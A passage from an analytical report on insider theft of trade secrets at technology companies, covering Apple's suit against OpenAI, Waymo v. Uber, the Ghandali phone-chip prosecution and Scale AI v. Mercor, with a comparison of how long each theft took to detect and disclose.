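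The hiring company holds all of these records, and a plaintiff can get them only through discovery. A plaintiff is unlikely to reach discovery without first alleging facts that make it plausible that the company used the trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for outside signs before suing, such as a sudden new capability, a similar product feature or a revealing patent application. WeRide had such a sign because a competitor demonstrated self-driving technology implausibly soon. xAI sued 22 days after Fraiture started at OpenAI, which left hardly any time for one to appear.

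Even a full set of records would not capture some valuable knowledge. An engineer who remembers that an approach failed at xAI can advise his new team not to try it. OpenAI might save months of work and a lot of computing power, and its logs would show only that it never ran the experiment.

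## Apple v. Liu: a lawsuit that led OpenAI to allege a leak of its own

Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit largely because xAI had alleged so little about OpenAI's own conduct. Apple alleged much more about that conduct when it sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026. It claimed that OpenAI used job interviews to draw out secrets about unreleased Apple hardware, which OpenAI denies. The case is now before Judge Edward Davila. In October, OpenAI alleged to Davila that one of its own former employees had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. OpenAI had learned of this from an investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit.

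Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names five defendants: Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer; Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer; OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; its commercial company; and io Products, the hardware start-up that Tan co-founded and OpenAI bought in 2025. Apple's trade-secret claims cover hardware design, manufacturing, components, testing and the supply chain. Liu's contract requires arbitration of disputes, except for preliminary injunctions, so a private arbitrator may decide part of Apple's dispute with him.

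### A kept laptop and a login bug

Liu left Apple on 22 January 2026, after eight years, to join OpenAI. Apple alleges that he ignored its attempts to arrange an exit interview and kept at least one work laptop. Around 9 February he tried to open Apple's network storage, a cloud system that holds confidential engineering files, and found he still had access. He allegedly wrote to Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague still at Apple, "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny". Apple blames a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug" for the access.

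Liu allegedly downloaded dozens of files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. The files included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards. Apple also accuses him of using Peng's work laptop and of coaching her on how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team". Peng joined OpenAI in April. Apple says other employees emailed confidential information to their personal accounts as they left for OpenAI.

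Apple got much of this from messages on work laptops. It does not say when it discovered Liu's downloads, so detection could have taken up to 151 days, the time from 9 February to the lawsuit. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February, early in its investigation, and that OpenAI never replied. Apple may therefore have been looking into departures to OpenAI while Liu was still downloading files.

Apple's server logs also showed that the bug had affected a few other users, who do not appear to have taken anything. Apple could evidently reconstruct who had opened which files, as Google could with Ding. But nothing in the complaint suggests that Apple received an alert that a former employee was downloading files. Such an alert should be easier to design than one for Ding's uploads, because a former employee has no legitimate reason to be in the company's storage. Perhaps the bug also made his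 activity look normal.

### What Apple lists among its controls

Apple describes its protections in eleven paragraphs, compared with xAI's single sentence. Employees sign a confidentiality agreement and take a yearly course. Apple says it opens project files only to people working on the project, and restricts some staff to certain buildings or parts of buildings. Its suppliers must use guards and cameras, track confidential materials and dispose of scrap securely.

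Apple also states that it disables access to its network storage when an employee leaves, but by its own account this failed in Liu's case. A company's description of a control is therefore weak evidence that the control works.

The eleven paragraphs do not mention data loss prevention software or what Apple does when a departing employee keeps a laptop. Google locked Ding's laptop remotely. Apple doesn't say whether it tried to lock Liu's, although it had been asking him to confirm that he had returned his devices.

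The complaint is also vague about how Apple keeps its own engineers from carrying hardware out of the building, though it gives more detail about how suppliers handle scrap. Tan allegedly told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate was surprised that people had done so, and said in a message that he "didn't know we could take those from the office". If the message is genuine, at least one engineer thought some colleagues had taken Apple components out of the office.

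Apple's exit checks may have become less effective too. Tan allegedly had an internal document, marked "Need to Know", that describes these checks, and OpenAI gave it to recruits before they resigned. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's procedures. Knowing what Apple checks could also have helped recruits take information without being caught.

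### OpenAI's answer: Apple caused the confusion

OpenAI asked Davila in August to dismiss the case. It argued that Apple had encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which mixed company files with private ones, and had then read personal iMessages left on company devices (Axios, *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit*, 2026). It also said that former colleagues had asked Liu to help them find information they needed for their work (Claims Journal, 2026).

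OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong*, a public reply to the lawsuit, reproduces some of these messages. On 23 January, the day after Liu left, an Apple employee told him that an AirDrop transfer had failed and would need restarting. The employee planned to finish it and then "click the sad button in workday", probably the step that recorded Liu's departure in Apple's personnel software. Liu suggested transferring the files in his "apple iCloud folder" too.

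The exchange looks like an ordinary handover, and it supports OpenAI's claim that Apple's exit process was untidy. But it took place more than two weeks before Liu allegedly discovered the bug, and it doesn't explain why he would have downloaded dozens of files in February or found his access funny.

The iCloud argument is stronger as a criticism of Apple's security in general. If engineers keep work files in personal accounts, Apple can't easily tell which copies were kept innocently. OpenAI adds that Apple makes employees leaving for a competitor go the same day, which gives them no time to sort their files with Apple's help. Apple replies that it provides a separate iCloud account for work, trains employees to keep the two apart, and does not pursue people who keep files by accident, according to WSVN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*, a CNN report. Same-day departures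 do help security by denying departing engineers two more weeks of access.

The two sides also disagree about how Apple got Liu's messages. Liu claims that he withdrew Apple's access to his iMessages on 26 January and that Apple kept reading them, according to Soha's *OpenAI kiện ngược Apple, tố ép nhà cung cấp*, a Vietnamese news report on the later counterclaims. The message about network storage came two weeks later. If he is right, Apple detected the downloads partly by reading a former employee's private messages, which would be a poor substitute for monitoring its own storage.

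### What OpenAI has to hand over

xAI's case ended before OpenAI had to explain how it keeps other companies' secrets out. Apple got further. On 13 October, Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to produce some evidence early, and called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Apple had accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

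*Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026), an article on the Italian technology site TuttoTech, describes Davila's order. The defendants had to provide forensic images (complete copies of devices) that they had already collected, and the checklists, guides and scripts that OpenAI's hardware group used to interview people from Apple. They also had to provide messages between Liu and Peng on the LINE app, and any technical presentations by candidates that referred to Apple technology. Davila allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan, Peng and company representatives under oath. He refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and found Apple's definition of "Apple Originated Information" too vague to use.

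A second order followed about two weeks later. TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini* reports that Apple may examine Liu's personal Mac mini and the records of his work since 23 January with AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude. It may also ask OpenAI's representatives what precautions the company took in interviews. Broader requests about OpenAI's devices and internal investigations must wait for ordinary discovery.

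These orders should produce answers that xAI never got, but those answers will probably go mostly to Apple's lawyers. The parties agreed that only outside counsel could see at least some of the documents, according to *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), a report by the news site Bot Mutiny that draws on the court's docket.

At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Apple has since said that OpenAI was "ordered" to stop using its information, but OpenAI's agreement was voluntary. The judge can enforce the agreement, but it is not a ruling that Apple proved its case.

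### The files that allegedly went the other way

Hours before that hearing, OpenAI filed its allegation about the former employee. He had left Apple for OpenAI, stayed for six months and returned to Apple. The Straits Times reports that the files he allegedly sent to personal accounts included images of unreleased hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI also alleged that he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said he sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June 2026, his last day, and that it discovered this in "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit".

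Apple answered the same day. It said that OpenAI had first raised the matter at 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October, and that Apple had begun investigating that afternoon. Apple said that by Monday it "had been unable to locate any OpenAI confidential information" and had asked for details that would help it search, but that OpenAI went to court instead of replying. OpenAI had made much the same complaint in the xAI case, where it said that its accuser would not specify which information to look for.

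Apple's denial is limited. A search over one weekend may miss things, and Apple presumably looked in its own systems, while OpenAI alleged that the files went to the employee's personal accounts. He could still have them there even if Apple has no copy. He could also have described OpenAI's plans from memory, leaving no file for Apple to find.

OpenAI turned the allegation into a formal counterclaim on 27 November, along with claims that Apple had put pressure on shared suppliers and restricted its employees unfairly. Soha reports that OpenAI calls the man "Employee X" and describes him as a former hardware and quality engineer at Apple who worked in OpenAI's operations group. One of the documents he allegedly sent was a 76-page procedure for measurements at suppliers. The main dates, as OpenAI alleges them or as the court record shows them, are these:

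| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Employee X joins OpenAI |
| 2 June 2026 | His last day, on which he allegedly sends some of the files |
| July 2026 | He allegedly presents OpenAI's hardware plans to Apple managers, at Apple's request |
| 10 July 2026 | Apple sues OpenAI |
| 9 October 2026 | OpenAI raises the matter with Apple |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI tells the court |
| 27 November 2026 | OpenAI files its counterclaims |

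OpenAI now suspects that taking the documents "may have been his reason for joining", as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*. In that passage, OpenAI bases its suspicion only on the timing, which would fit just as well if he had disliked his new job and left with some files. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information. It says it has found no evidence for the allegations and would work with OpenAI to deal with any OpenAI information found on its systems.

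### What the allegation would disclose if true

If OpenAI is right, one of its employees sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to his personal accounts, and OpenAI did not stop him or notice at the time. He apparently didn't need a trick like Ding's use of Apple Notes or a bug like the one in Apple's storage. A review of his recent transfers when he resigned would probably have found the files, especially those sent on his last day. OpenAI either did no such review or missed the files.

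Because the investigation arose from the lawsuit, OpenAI cannot have found the files before 10 July, 38 days after Employee X left. It must have known about them by 9 October, 129 days after he left. It therefore disclosed the incident between five and 96 days after discovering it. OpenAI publishes reports on some of its other security incidents, but it apparently first disclosed this one in a court filing.

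The way OpenAI found the files is also worrying. A company being sued must preserve relevant evidence, so its lawyers often hire examiners to copy and search employees' devices and accounts. In this case they presumably concentrated on people who had come from Apple. If an employee had taken similar files to a company that wasn't suing OpenAI, this search might never have reached him. The find suggests that OpenAI's routine checks were not enough to rule out other cases, though it doesn't show that there were any.

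The allegation comes from OpenAI's lawyers, and no court has tested it. OpenAI had an obvious motive to make it just before a hearing it seemed likely to lose, which is a reason to doubt its claims about Apple's motives and how Apple used the files. Its account of how it discovered the leak deserves somewhat more trust, because the account is embarrassing and OpenAI could have accused Apple without giving it. OpenAI should also have records of the transfers, which Apple's lawyers can demand to see.

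Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the leak reveals little about how the company protects its AI models. The reported files concern a device and the factories that might make it. OpenAI has not accused Employee X of taking model weights or training code, and neither company has described the controls around OpenAI's weights. *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, also says that the dispute does not centre on AI models. People in operations have to exchange documents with suppliers constantly, so OpenAI may well give them more freedom to send files out than it gives people who work with weights.

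Some of the apparent weakness could still affect more than the hardware group. Companies usually run exit checks and monitor email centrally, so a failure to review one person's last-day transfers may reflect how OpenAI treats everyone who leaves. The counterclaim could produce evidence about this, because OpenAI must now prove that it took reasonable measures to protect its own secrets, and Apple can use discovery to challenge that. The trial is scheduled for 19 July 2027, though the companies could settle first.

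## Waymo v. Uber, the Google phone-chip prosecution and Scale AI v. Mercor

If Apple's suit against OpenAI goes to trial in July 2027, Apple's staff will have to answer questions that xAI's staff have so far avoided. Engineers at Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project, had to answer such questions in February 2018, when Waymo took Uber to trial over files that a senior engineer had copied. The case had nothing to do with language models, but it shows how much more the public learns when a suit gets past the complaint.

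Two newer cases have produced far less evidence. In one, prosecutors accuse three engineers of stealing phone-chip secrets from Google and other companies, partly by photographing screens. In the other, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor over documents about Scale's customers.

### How Waymo found the download

Anthony Levandowski was in charge of Google's engineering team for lidar, the laser sensors that give a self-driving car a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. His new company, Otto, launched publicly in May, and in August Uber announced that it would buy Otto, reportedly for $680 million. Waymo (2017) sued both companies the following February. Its complaint alleged this sequence of events in December 2015:

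- On 3 December, Levandowski searched for instructions on how to reach the server that held the lidar designs.
- On 11 December, he installed the necessary software on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files, 9.7 gigabytes in all.
- On 14 December, he attached a memory card to the laptop for about eight hours.
- On 18 December, he reformatted the laptop. He then used it for a few minutes and never again.

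Waymo added sworn evidence in March 2017, when it asked for an injunction. Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, declared that the company's network logs showed that 14,000 files had been downloaded, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech*.

According to its complaint, Waymo was worried by the sudden resignations, Otto's quick launch and Uber's purchase of Otto, so in the summer of 2016 it investigated the people who had left for Otto and found the download. Later, on 13 December 2016, a supplier of lidar parts copied a Waymo employee, apparently by accident, on an email thread called "OTTO FILES". The email included a drawing of a circuit board that looked strikingly like Waymo's own. Waymo (2017) featured this "unexpected email" prominently when it announced the lawsuit, which can give the impression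 that the email exposed the theft.

The email therefore mattered because it suggested that Uber was *using* the designs. Waymo then requested public records from Nevada officials and received a filing in which Otto described its lidar as "in-house custom built". (The complaint dates the request to February 2016, which must be a mistake for 2017.) Waymo sued two weeks after receiving the filing. It had evidence of both the taking and the use before discovery began, whereas xAI's suit against OpenAI failed largely for lack of evidence of use.

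Going by these dates, Waymo took roughly six to nine months to find the download, and a similar time after that to make it public. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the download set off an alert. Waymo also alleged that a hardware engineer downloaded three confidential files on the day he resigned in July 2016, and that a supply chain manager took files about a month before leaving.

### What came out at trial

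Waymo said in its complaint that it had "stringent" protections, including encrypted networks, two-step login, cameras, guards and need-to-know access. These sound much like any other company's security measures. Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who had designed the server, gave the jury a less flattering account.

In 2016, Zbrozek had told the company's lawyers that the files were "low value" and that Waymo had considered putting them on another company's server. He had also said that Levandowski's download didn't alarm him, because hardware engineers routinely copied everything. At trial, Courthouse News reported, Uber's lawyer pointed out that each login copied the whole collection to the employee's computer, and asked whether Zbrozek knew of anyone who monitored this. Zbrozek said no, but added that "nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either".

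On the witness stand, Zbrozek changed his mind about the value of the files and said that the server held all the electronics for a self-driving car. Uber revealed that a Waymo lawyer had told him, the day before Waymo sued, that Google wanted him to call everything on the server confidential. His earlier remarks seem more trustworthy on how engineers used the server, since he made them before the lawsuit and they didn't help his employer. They are less useful on what the designs were worth to a competitor, because he was irritated by the investigation and testified that he didn't know what a trade secret was.

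His testimony also changes how to interpret the figure of 14,000 files. If every login copied the whole collection, the number probably reflects the size of the collection more than whether Levandowski picked out valuable files. An alert for large downloads would have gone off constantly. Uber's lawyer used this to argue that Levandowski had downloaded the files inadvertently, but that doesn't explain the memory card or the reformatted laptop. A forensic expert testified that Levandowski had also copied the files from his personal laptop to external devices (*Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say*, Los Angeles Times). A better alert would have been triggered by a combination of unusual events, such as a manager looking up how to reach a design server, copying everything on it and attaching a memory card three days later.

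Another engineer, Pierre-Yves Droz, admitted taking home an old lidar device and using it in an art installation at the Burning Man festival. This embarrassed Waymo, but because the device was old, the incident is little evidence of how the company guarded its current designs.

Discovery revealed at least as much about Uber, the hiring company. Before it bought Otto, Uber commissioned a report from the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg on whether Levandowski still had Google's data. Uber fought to keep the report from Waymo until an appeals court ordered Uber to hand it over in September 2017. Relativity, which makes the software Stroz used, says the firm processed more than 1.5 million files and concluded that Levandowski had kept Google data on his personal laptop and accessed it there. The judge postponed the trial from October to give Waymo time to study the report.

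Less than two weeks before the October trial date, Uber told Waymo that it had just found 15,000 of Levandowski's Otto emails, along with about 85 gigabytes of documents, Magistrate Judge Corley noted in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017).

Uber said in a court filing that it had never told Levandowski to take the files, according to Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo’s Files* (2017). Even if true, this doesn't settle whether Uber knew he had them. In May 2017, Judge William Alsup had ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from lidar work. He wrote that the evidence indicated Uber "knew or should have known" that Levandowski had the files when it hired him, Fortune (2017) reported. This was a preliminary ruling, made before trial. The public knows far more about how Uber examined an incoming engineer than about how OpenAI examined one.

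Waymo and Uber settled on the fifth day of the trial for $245 million, according to Liedtke (2019) in *Ex-Google Engineer Charged in Uber Self-Driving Theft Case*. The jury therefore never decided whether Waymo's measures were reasonable, though it had heard unusually candid testimony about them.

### One guilty plea out of 33 counts

Alsup had also recommended a criminal investigation, an unusual step for a judge in a civil case. In August 2019 the U.S. Department of Justice obtained an indictment of Levandowski on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each file he allegedly took or tried to take. Twenty-six of the files were on the design server and seven were on Google Drive, the company's shared document storage. According to the indictment, engineers had to email an administrator for a username and password to use the server. Prosecutors alleged that Levandowski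 moved the server files to his personal laptop on 14 December 2015, the same day Waymo said he attached the memory card.

On 4 August 2020 he pleaded guilty to a single count, which concerned an internal Google Drive document called "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015" that tracked the project's progress. The count did not involve any of the circuit boards at the centre of the civil case. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber, and that the loss from his theft could reasonably be put at up to $1.5 million. He also admitted downloading thousands of other project files to his own laptop, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*).

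Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo about $756,000. He called the offense the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. He delayed the prison term because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

The pardon removed Levandowski's punishment, but his admissions are still good evidence because he made them in court and against his own interest. They cover less than most summaries of the case suggest. He admitted that one planning document was a trade secret, which implies that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect it. He made no such admission about the lidar designs, and no court or jury decided whether they were trade secrets.

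### Photographs of screens

Levandowski left a trail because each of his steps involved a file on a Google laptop or server. The defendants in *United States v. Ghandali* allegedly learned to avoid leaving one. Federal prosecutors in California indicted three engineers on 18 February 2026, and agents arrested them the next day. Samaneh Ghandali had been a hardware engineer at Google, and her younger sister Soroor had been an intern there. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at another chip company. *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he had applied to Google several times without success.

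The Google secrets concern Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones, rather than the data-centre chips in Ding's case. Prosecutors say the stolen material is partly about processor security and cryptography. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment has one count of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft, and one of obstruction. None is for economic espionage, so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant to help the Iranian government.

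According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Samaneh sent hundreds of files to a communications platform while she worked at Google, using channels that bore the defendants' first names. Soroor allegedly sent files there too. Copies allegedly later reached their personal devices, Khosravi's work device and a work device at the company that hired Soroor after Google. If so, Google's secrets were on devices belonging to two other technology companies, which presumably didn't know.

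Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. Prosecutors did not say what the systems had detected. Google says its protections include logging transfers to outside platforms such as Telegram, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*, citing CNBC, so the systems most likely detected her activity from the log of her transfers. A Google spokesperson said the company found the theft through routine monitoring and referred it to the authorities after an internal investigation, according to Fox LA's *Three engineers charged with allegedly stealing Google trade secrets*.

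On this account, Google did better than it would with Ding a few months later, when it needed an outside tip to find his main uploads. But by the time it acted, Samaneh had allegedly sent out hundreds of files. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't date the first transfer, so it is unclear how long Google took to detect the activity. According to a timeline on Fintool, a financial research site, Google caught Soroor copying files to a USB drive as early as June 2022. If that is right, Google had a warning about one sister 14 months before it cut off the other's access. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention this incident, and the claim needs confirmation from the indictment before anyone relies on it.

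After losing her access, Samaneh signed an affidavit saying that she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say this was false and allege that she and Khosravi then searched for how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them. Over the following months, the couple allegedly photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and from Khosravi's employer.

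Data loss prevention software can't detect an employee photographing a screen because it monitors file transfers, and a photograph doesn't involve one. The computer displays a document that the employee has permission to read, as it would during normal work, and the employee copies it with a phone the company doesn't control.

The photographs in this case were also of two kinds. Some showed copies of Google's files that, prosecutors say, the couple opened on their own devices after Samaneh had lost access to Google's systems. Google couldn't have monitored those devices, so it could no longer stop the loss. The others showed Khosravi's work screen while he still had his job. Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of his employer's trade secrets on that screen the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023. Even excellent file-tracking software could have missed all of them.

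Companies have some other defences:

- They can keep a log of which documents an employee opens. Someone who opens two hundred design pages late at night and changes none of them may deserve a question, although engineers also read a lot for good reasons.
- They can put a faint pattern on the screen that identifies the user. This discourages photographs and helps to trace one, but only if somebody finds it.
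- They can restrict the most sensitive documents to rooms where phones are forbidden, which is probably the most effective measure and certainly the most annoying. It doesn't work for people who work at home.

A few dozen photographs can capture a circuit diagram, a list of training settings or the plan for next year's chip, but photographs are nearly useless for stealing model weights. If a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and a readable screen shows about 5 kilobytes of text, a thief would need about 100 million photographs to copy them.

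Headlines about secrets going to Iran should be read with care, because the prosecutors' announcement doesn't say that anybody there received them. Prosecutors allege in general terms that the defendants moved documents from Google and other companies to places that included Iran. The two specific incidents they describe in Iran involve only information from Khosravi's employer. A device linked to Samaneh opened the 24 photographs, and Khosravi opened other trade secrets. Antena 3 reported that prosecutors also said Khosravi had served in the Iranian army, but this is weak evidence of anything because military service is compulsory for most Iranian men.

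The case became public about two and a half years after Google's discovery. The defendants were due back in court on 20 February 2026 to identify their lawyers, and there appear to be no reports of a plea or trial since. They are presumed innocent. The obstruction charge carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each count of theft.

### The customers in a supplier's files

Suppliers can expose a customer's designs, as one parts maker did when it accidentally sent Waymo a drawing of a competitor's circuit board. Waymo had tried to limit this risk by buying lidar components from many companies and assembling them itself, so that no single supplier knew the whole design. An AI developer that buys training data faces a similar risk, but the order alone can be revealing.

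Scale AI's workers label data, write sample answers and grade models' answers. *Scale AI versus Mercor* (Combs, 2025) lists Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the company's customers. On 3 September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, a younger competitor, and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while talking to Mercor, which he joined that August. He had also allegedly met Mercor's chief executive while still at Scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). The documents included strategies for a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). The complaint identified one customer only as "Customer A".

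Reports of the suit don't describe what was in the strategies. They may have been mostly about prices and which executives to call. But documents about a data customer can easily reveal the customer's plans too. Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, wants its next model to be good at tax law. It orders 20,000 worked tax problems for delivery by November, and sends its supplier a grading guide and examples of its current model's mistakes. A competitor that saw these documents would learn what Larkfield is working on, roughly when it hopes to finish, how much it is spending and where its current model is weak. The grading guide might save the competitor weeks of work.

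Larkfield's own security would be of little help. The supplier decides which of its employees can open the order and whether they can save it to a private account. If somebody takes it, the evidence is in the supplier's logs, and the supplier decides whether to sue. Larkfield might find out only if its contract requires the supplier to tell it. Even an accurate description of how Larkfield guards its own servers wouldn't cover any of this.

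Surya Midha, one of Mercor's founders, said that Ling had told the company he had old documents in a personal Google Drive. Midha said that Mercor had never accessed them, was investigating and had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor* also quotes him as saying that Mercor had contacted Scale six days earlier and offered to have Ling destroy the files. Ling said that Scale had asked him not to do anything with them and that he was waiting for instructions, according to *Bay Area AI companies embroiled in trade secrets fight*.

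Scale was probably right to refuse a quick deletion. The files and the account's records could show when Ling saved each document, whether he opened it after changing jobs and whether he shared it. Deleting the files would have destroyed much of that evidence, and Scale would have had to take his word that no other copies existed. Mercor's denial covers only access to the Drive, not the separate allegation that its employees discussed Scale's business strategies with Ling while he still worked at Scale. Such discussions would not have required the files.

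No outcome has become public. Law360's page of coverage of the case, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), lists only a story about the filing of the lawsuit. The companies may have settled or gone to arbitration, but either would be a guess. Customer A's competitors and the public will not learn what was in the documents unless the parties file them in open court.

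## The cases compared: what they show and how far to trust them

Scale AI's suit against Mercor has produced little beyond an accusation, while Ding's prosecution led to a trial at which Google employees testified. The table compares the cases through the eight people about whom the most is known. The status column matters as much as the figures because only Ding's row is based on a verdict.

| Person and owner | Material | Route out | What recorded it | What prompted discovery | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Status |
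|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip and data-centre designs | Apple Notes, then PDFs to a personal account | Network logs | Outside tip | 587 days | 67 days | Jury found theft; appeal pending |
| Li, xAI | Confidential files, allegedly all the source code | Upload to personal storage | Data loss prevention logs | Log review | 17 days | 17 days | Alleged; xAI says he admitted it |
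| Fraiture, xAI | Source code | AirDrop to a personal device | Not public | Perhaps the Li investigation | 11–55 days, if so | 0–44 days, if so | Alleged |
| Liu, Apple | Hardware files | Downloads through a login bug | Server logs, messages on a work laptop | Apple's investigation | Several weeks to 151 days | Remainder of the 151 days | Alleged; disputed |
| Employee X, OpenAI | Hardware and supplier files | Sent to personal accounts | Not public | Apple's lawsuit | 38–129 days from his last day | 5–96 days | Alleged; Apple says it found no evidence |
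| Levandowski, Google | Lidar designs, planning documents | Laptop download, memory card | Network logs | Resignations and a competitor's launch | 6–9 months | 5–8 months | Theft of one document admitted; testimony about the rest |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Google | Phone-chip documents | Communications platform, then photographs | Google's security systems | Google's monitoring | Not public | About 30 months | Alleged |
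| Ling, Scale AI | Customer strategies | Personal Google Drive | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Alleged; he acknowledged having files |

### Counting the days

Google found the bulk of what Ding had taken on 29 December 2023, 587 days after his first charged upload on 21 May 2022. Prosecutors filed the first indictment 67 days later, on 5 March 2024. In Li's case, the log review took place on 11 August 2025, 17 days after the alleged copying on 25 July. xAI sued 17 days after the review, on 28 August.

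The 587-day lag for Ding is counted from his first upload. The counts in the superseding indictment, US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2025), date all but one of the thefts from about 1 June 2022, which would shorten the lag to 576 days. Google could also fairly object that counting from the first upload penalises it for how long Ding kept going. Counted from the last charged upload, on 2 May 2023, the lag is still 241 days. Of the 587 days, 21 came after Google's investigator had questioned him about a different upload.

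We know several of the other lags only as ranges. Apple (2026) says that Liu downloaded files over several weeks and that it ended his access as soon as it learned of the breach, so Apple must have taken at least several weeks to notice. Apple also alleges that Tan emailed himself information about its suppliers in the months before he left. He co-founded io Products in 2024, so those emails were probably more than a year old when Apple began investigating departures to OpenAI. Apple doesn't say whether anyone had looked at them before then.

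For OpenAI, the 38 to 129 days are a minimum. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI, eski bir çalışanını yapay zeka cihazıyla ilgili bilgileri Apple'a sızdırmakla suçladı*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI alleges that Employee X sent the last file on his final day. He presumably sent others earlier, and OpenAI has not said publicly when he sent the first.

The disclosure lag mostly reflects when lawyers and prosecutors acted, so it is a poor measure of security. xAI could choose when to sue, but Google referred the Ghandali case to the authorities and then had to wait about 30 months for a public indictment.

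### Four patterns and their exceptions

In at least four of the eight cases, and probably five, the owner could later trace the transfers in its logs, but nothing had stopped them at the time. Apple describes another example, in which one of its employees allegedly began taking screenshots and downloading files about a secret project in the hours before an interview with Tan. Apple evidently has some record of this, but it doesn't claim that any control interrupted the employee.

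This pattern partly reflects which cases reach court. If software blocks an upload, the owner has little to sue over, and if nothing records the upload, the owner rarely has enough evidence to sue. Most of the remaining cases involve transfers that a company logged and allowed. The clearest exception is the 24 photographs that Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took of her husband's work screen. Prosecutors probably learned of them from the personal device used to open them later in Iran.

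Google and xAI also relied on signed statements from people who were lying, according to the evidence or allegations. Ding's affidavit ended an investigation, and Li's certificate let him leave without one. Google did better with Samaneh Ghandali, because it had already revoked her access when she signed. Her affidavit may even have helped the authorities, because a false denial is useful evidence that someone knew the copying was wrong. The U.S. Attorney's Office lists false affidavits, given to more than one company, among the ways the defendants allegedly hid what they had done. Liu didn't answer Apple's messages about signing an exit reminder. That refusal may be more informative than a signature, provided that somebody follows it up.

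Outside events prompted the discovery in three cases: a tip about Ding, Apple's lawsuit for Employee X, and the launch and sale of Levandowski's company. Li's and Samaneh Ghandali's employers say that internal monitoring caught them. Internal monitoring also looks faster where the dates are public. It took 17 days to catch Li and at most six to detect Ding's December 2023 upload, while most of the thefts that outsiders helped to expose took months or longer to discover. The comparison somewhat favors monitoring, though, because a team that reviews last month's logs can find only last month's thefts, and older ones will come to light only through outsiders, if at all.

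Wide access for trusted staff is common in these cases but not universal. Li allegedly had access to parts of xAI's whole technology stack, and anyone who logged in to Waymo's lidar server received a copy of everything on it. But Liu had no right to any access by February 2026 and allegedly got in through a bug and a colleague's laptop. Narrower permissions wouldn't have protected Khosravi's employer either, if he needed the photographed documents for his job.

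Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano, of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center, reported in *Insider Threat Control* (2011) that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They proposed searching the logs for that period. Such a search would probably have caught Li and Employee X. It would have found Ding's upload of 2 December but missed more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. It would also have missed Levandowski's download of the lidar designs, 47 days before he resigned. A 30-day search is therefore a good minimum, but an engineer can defeat it by copying files earlier.

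### No accusation about model weights

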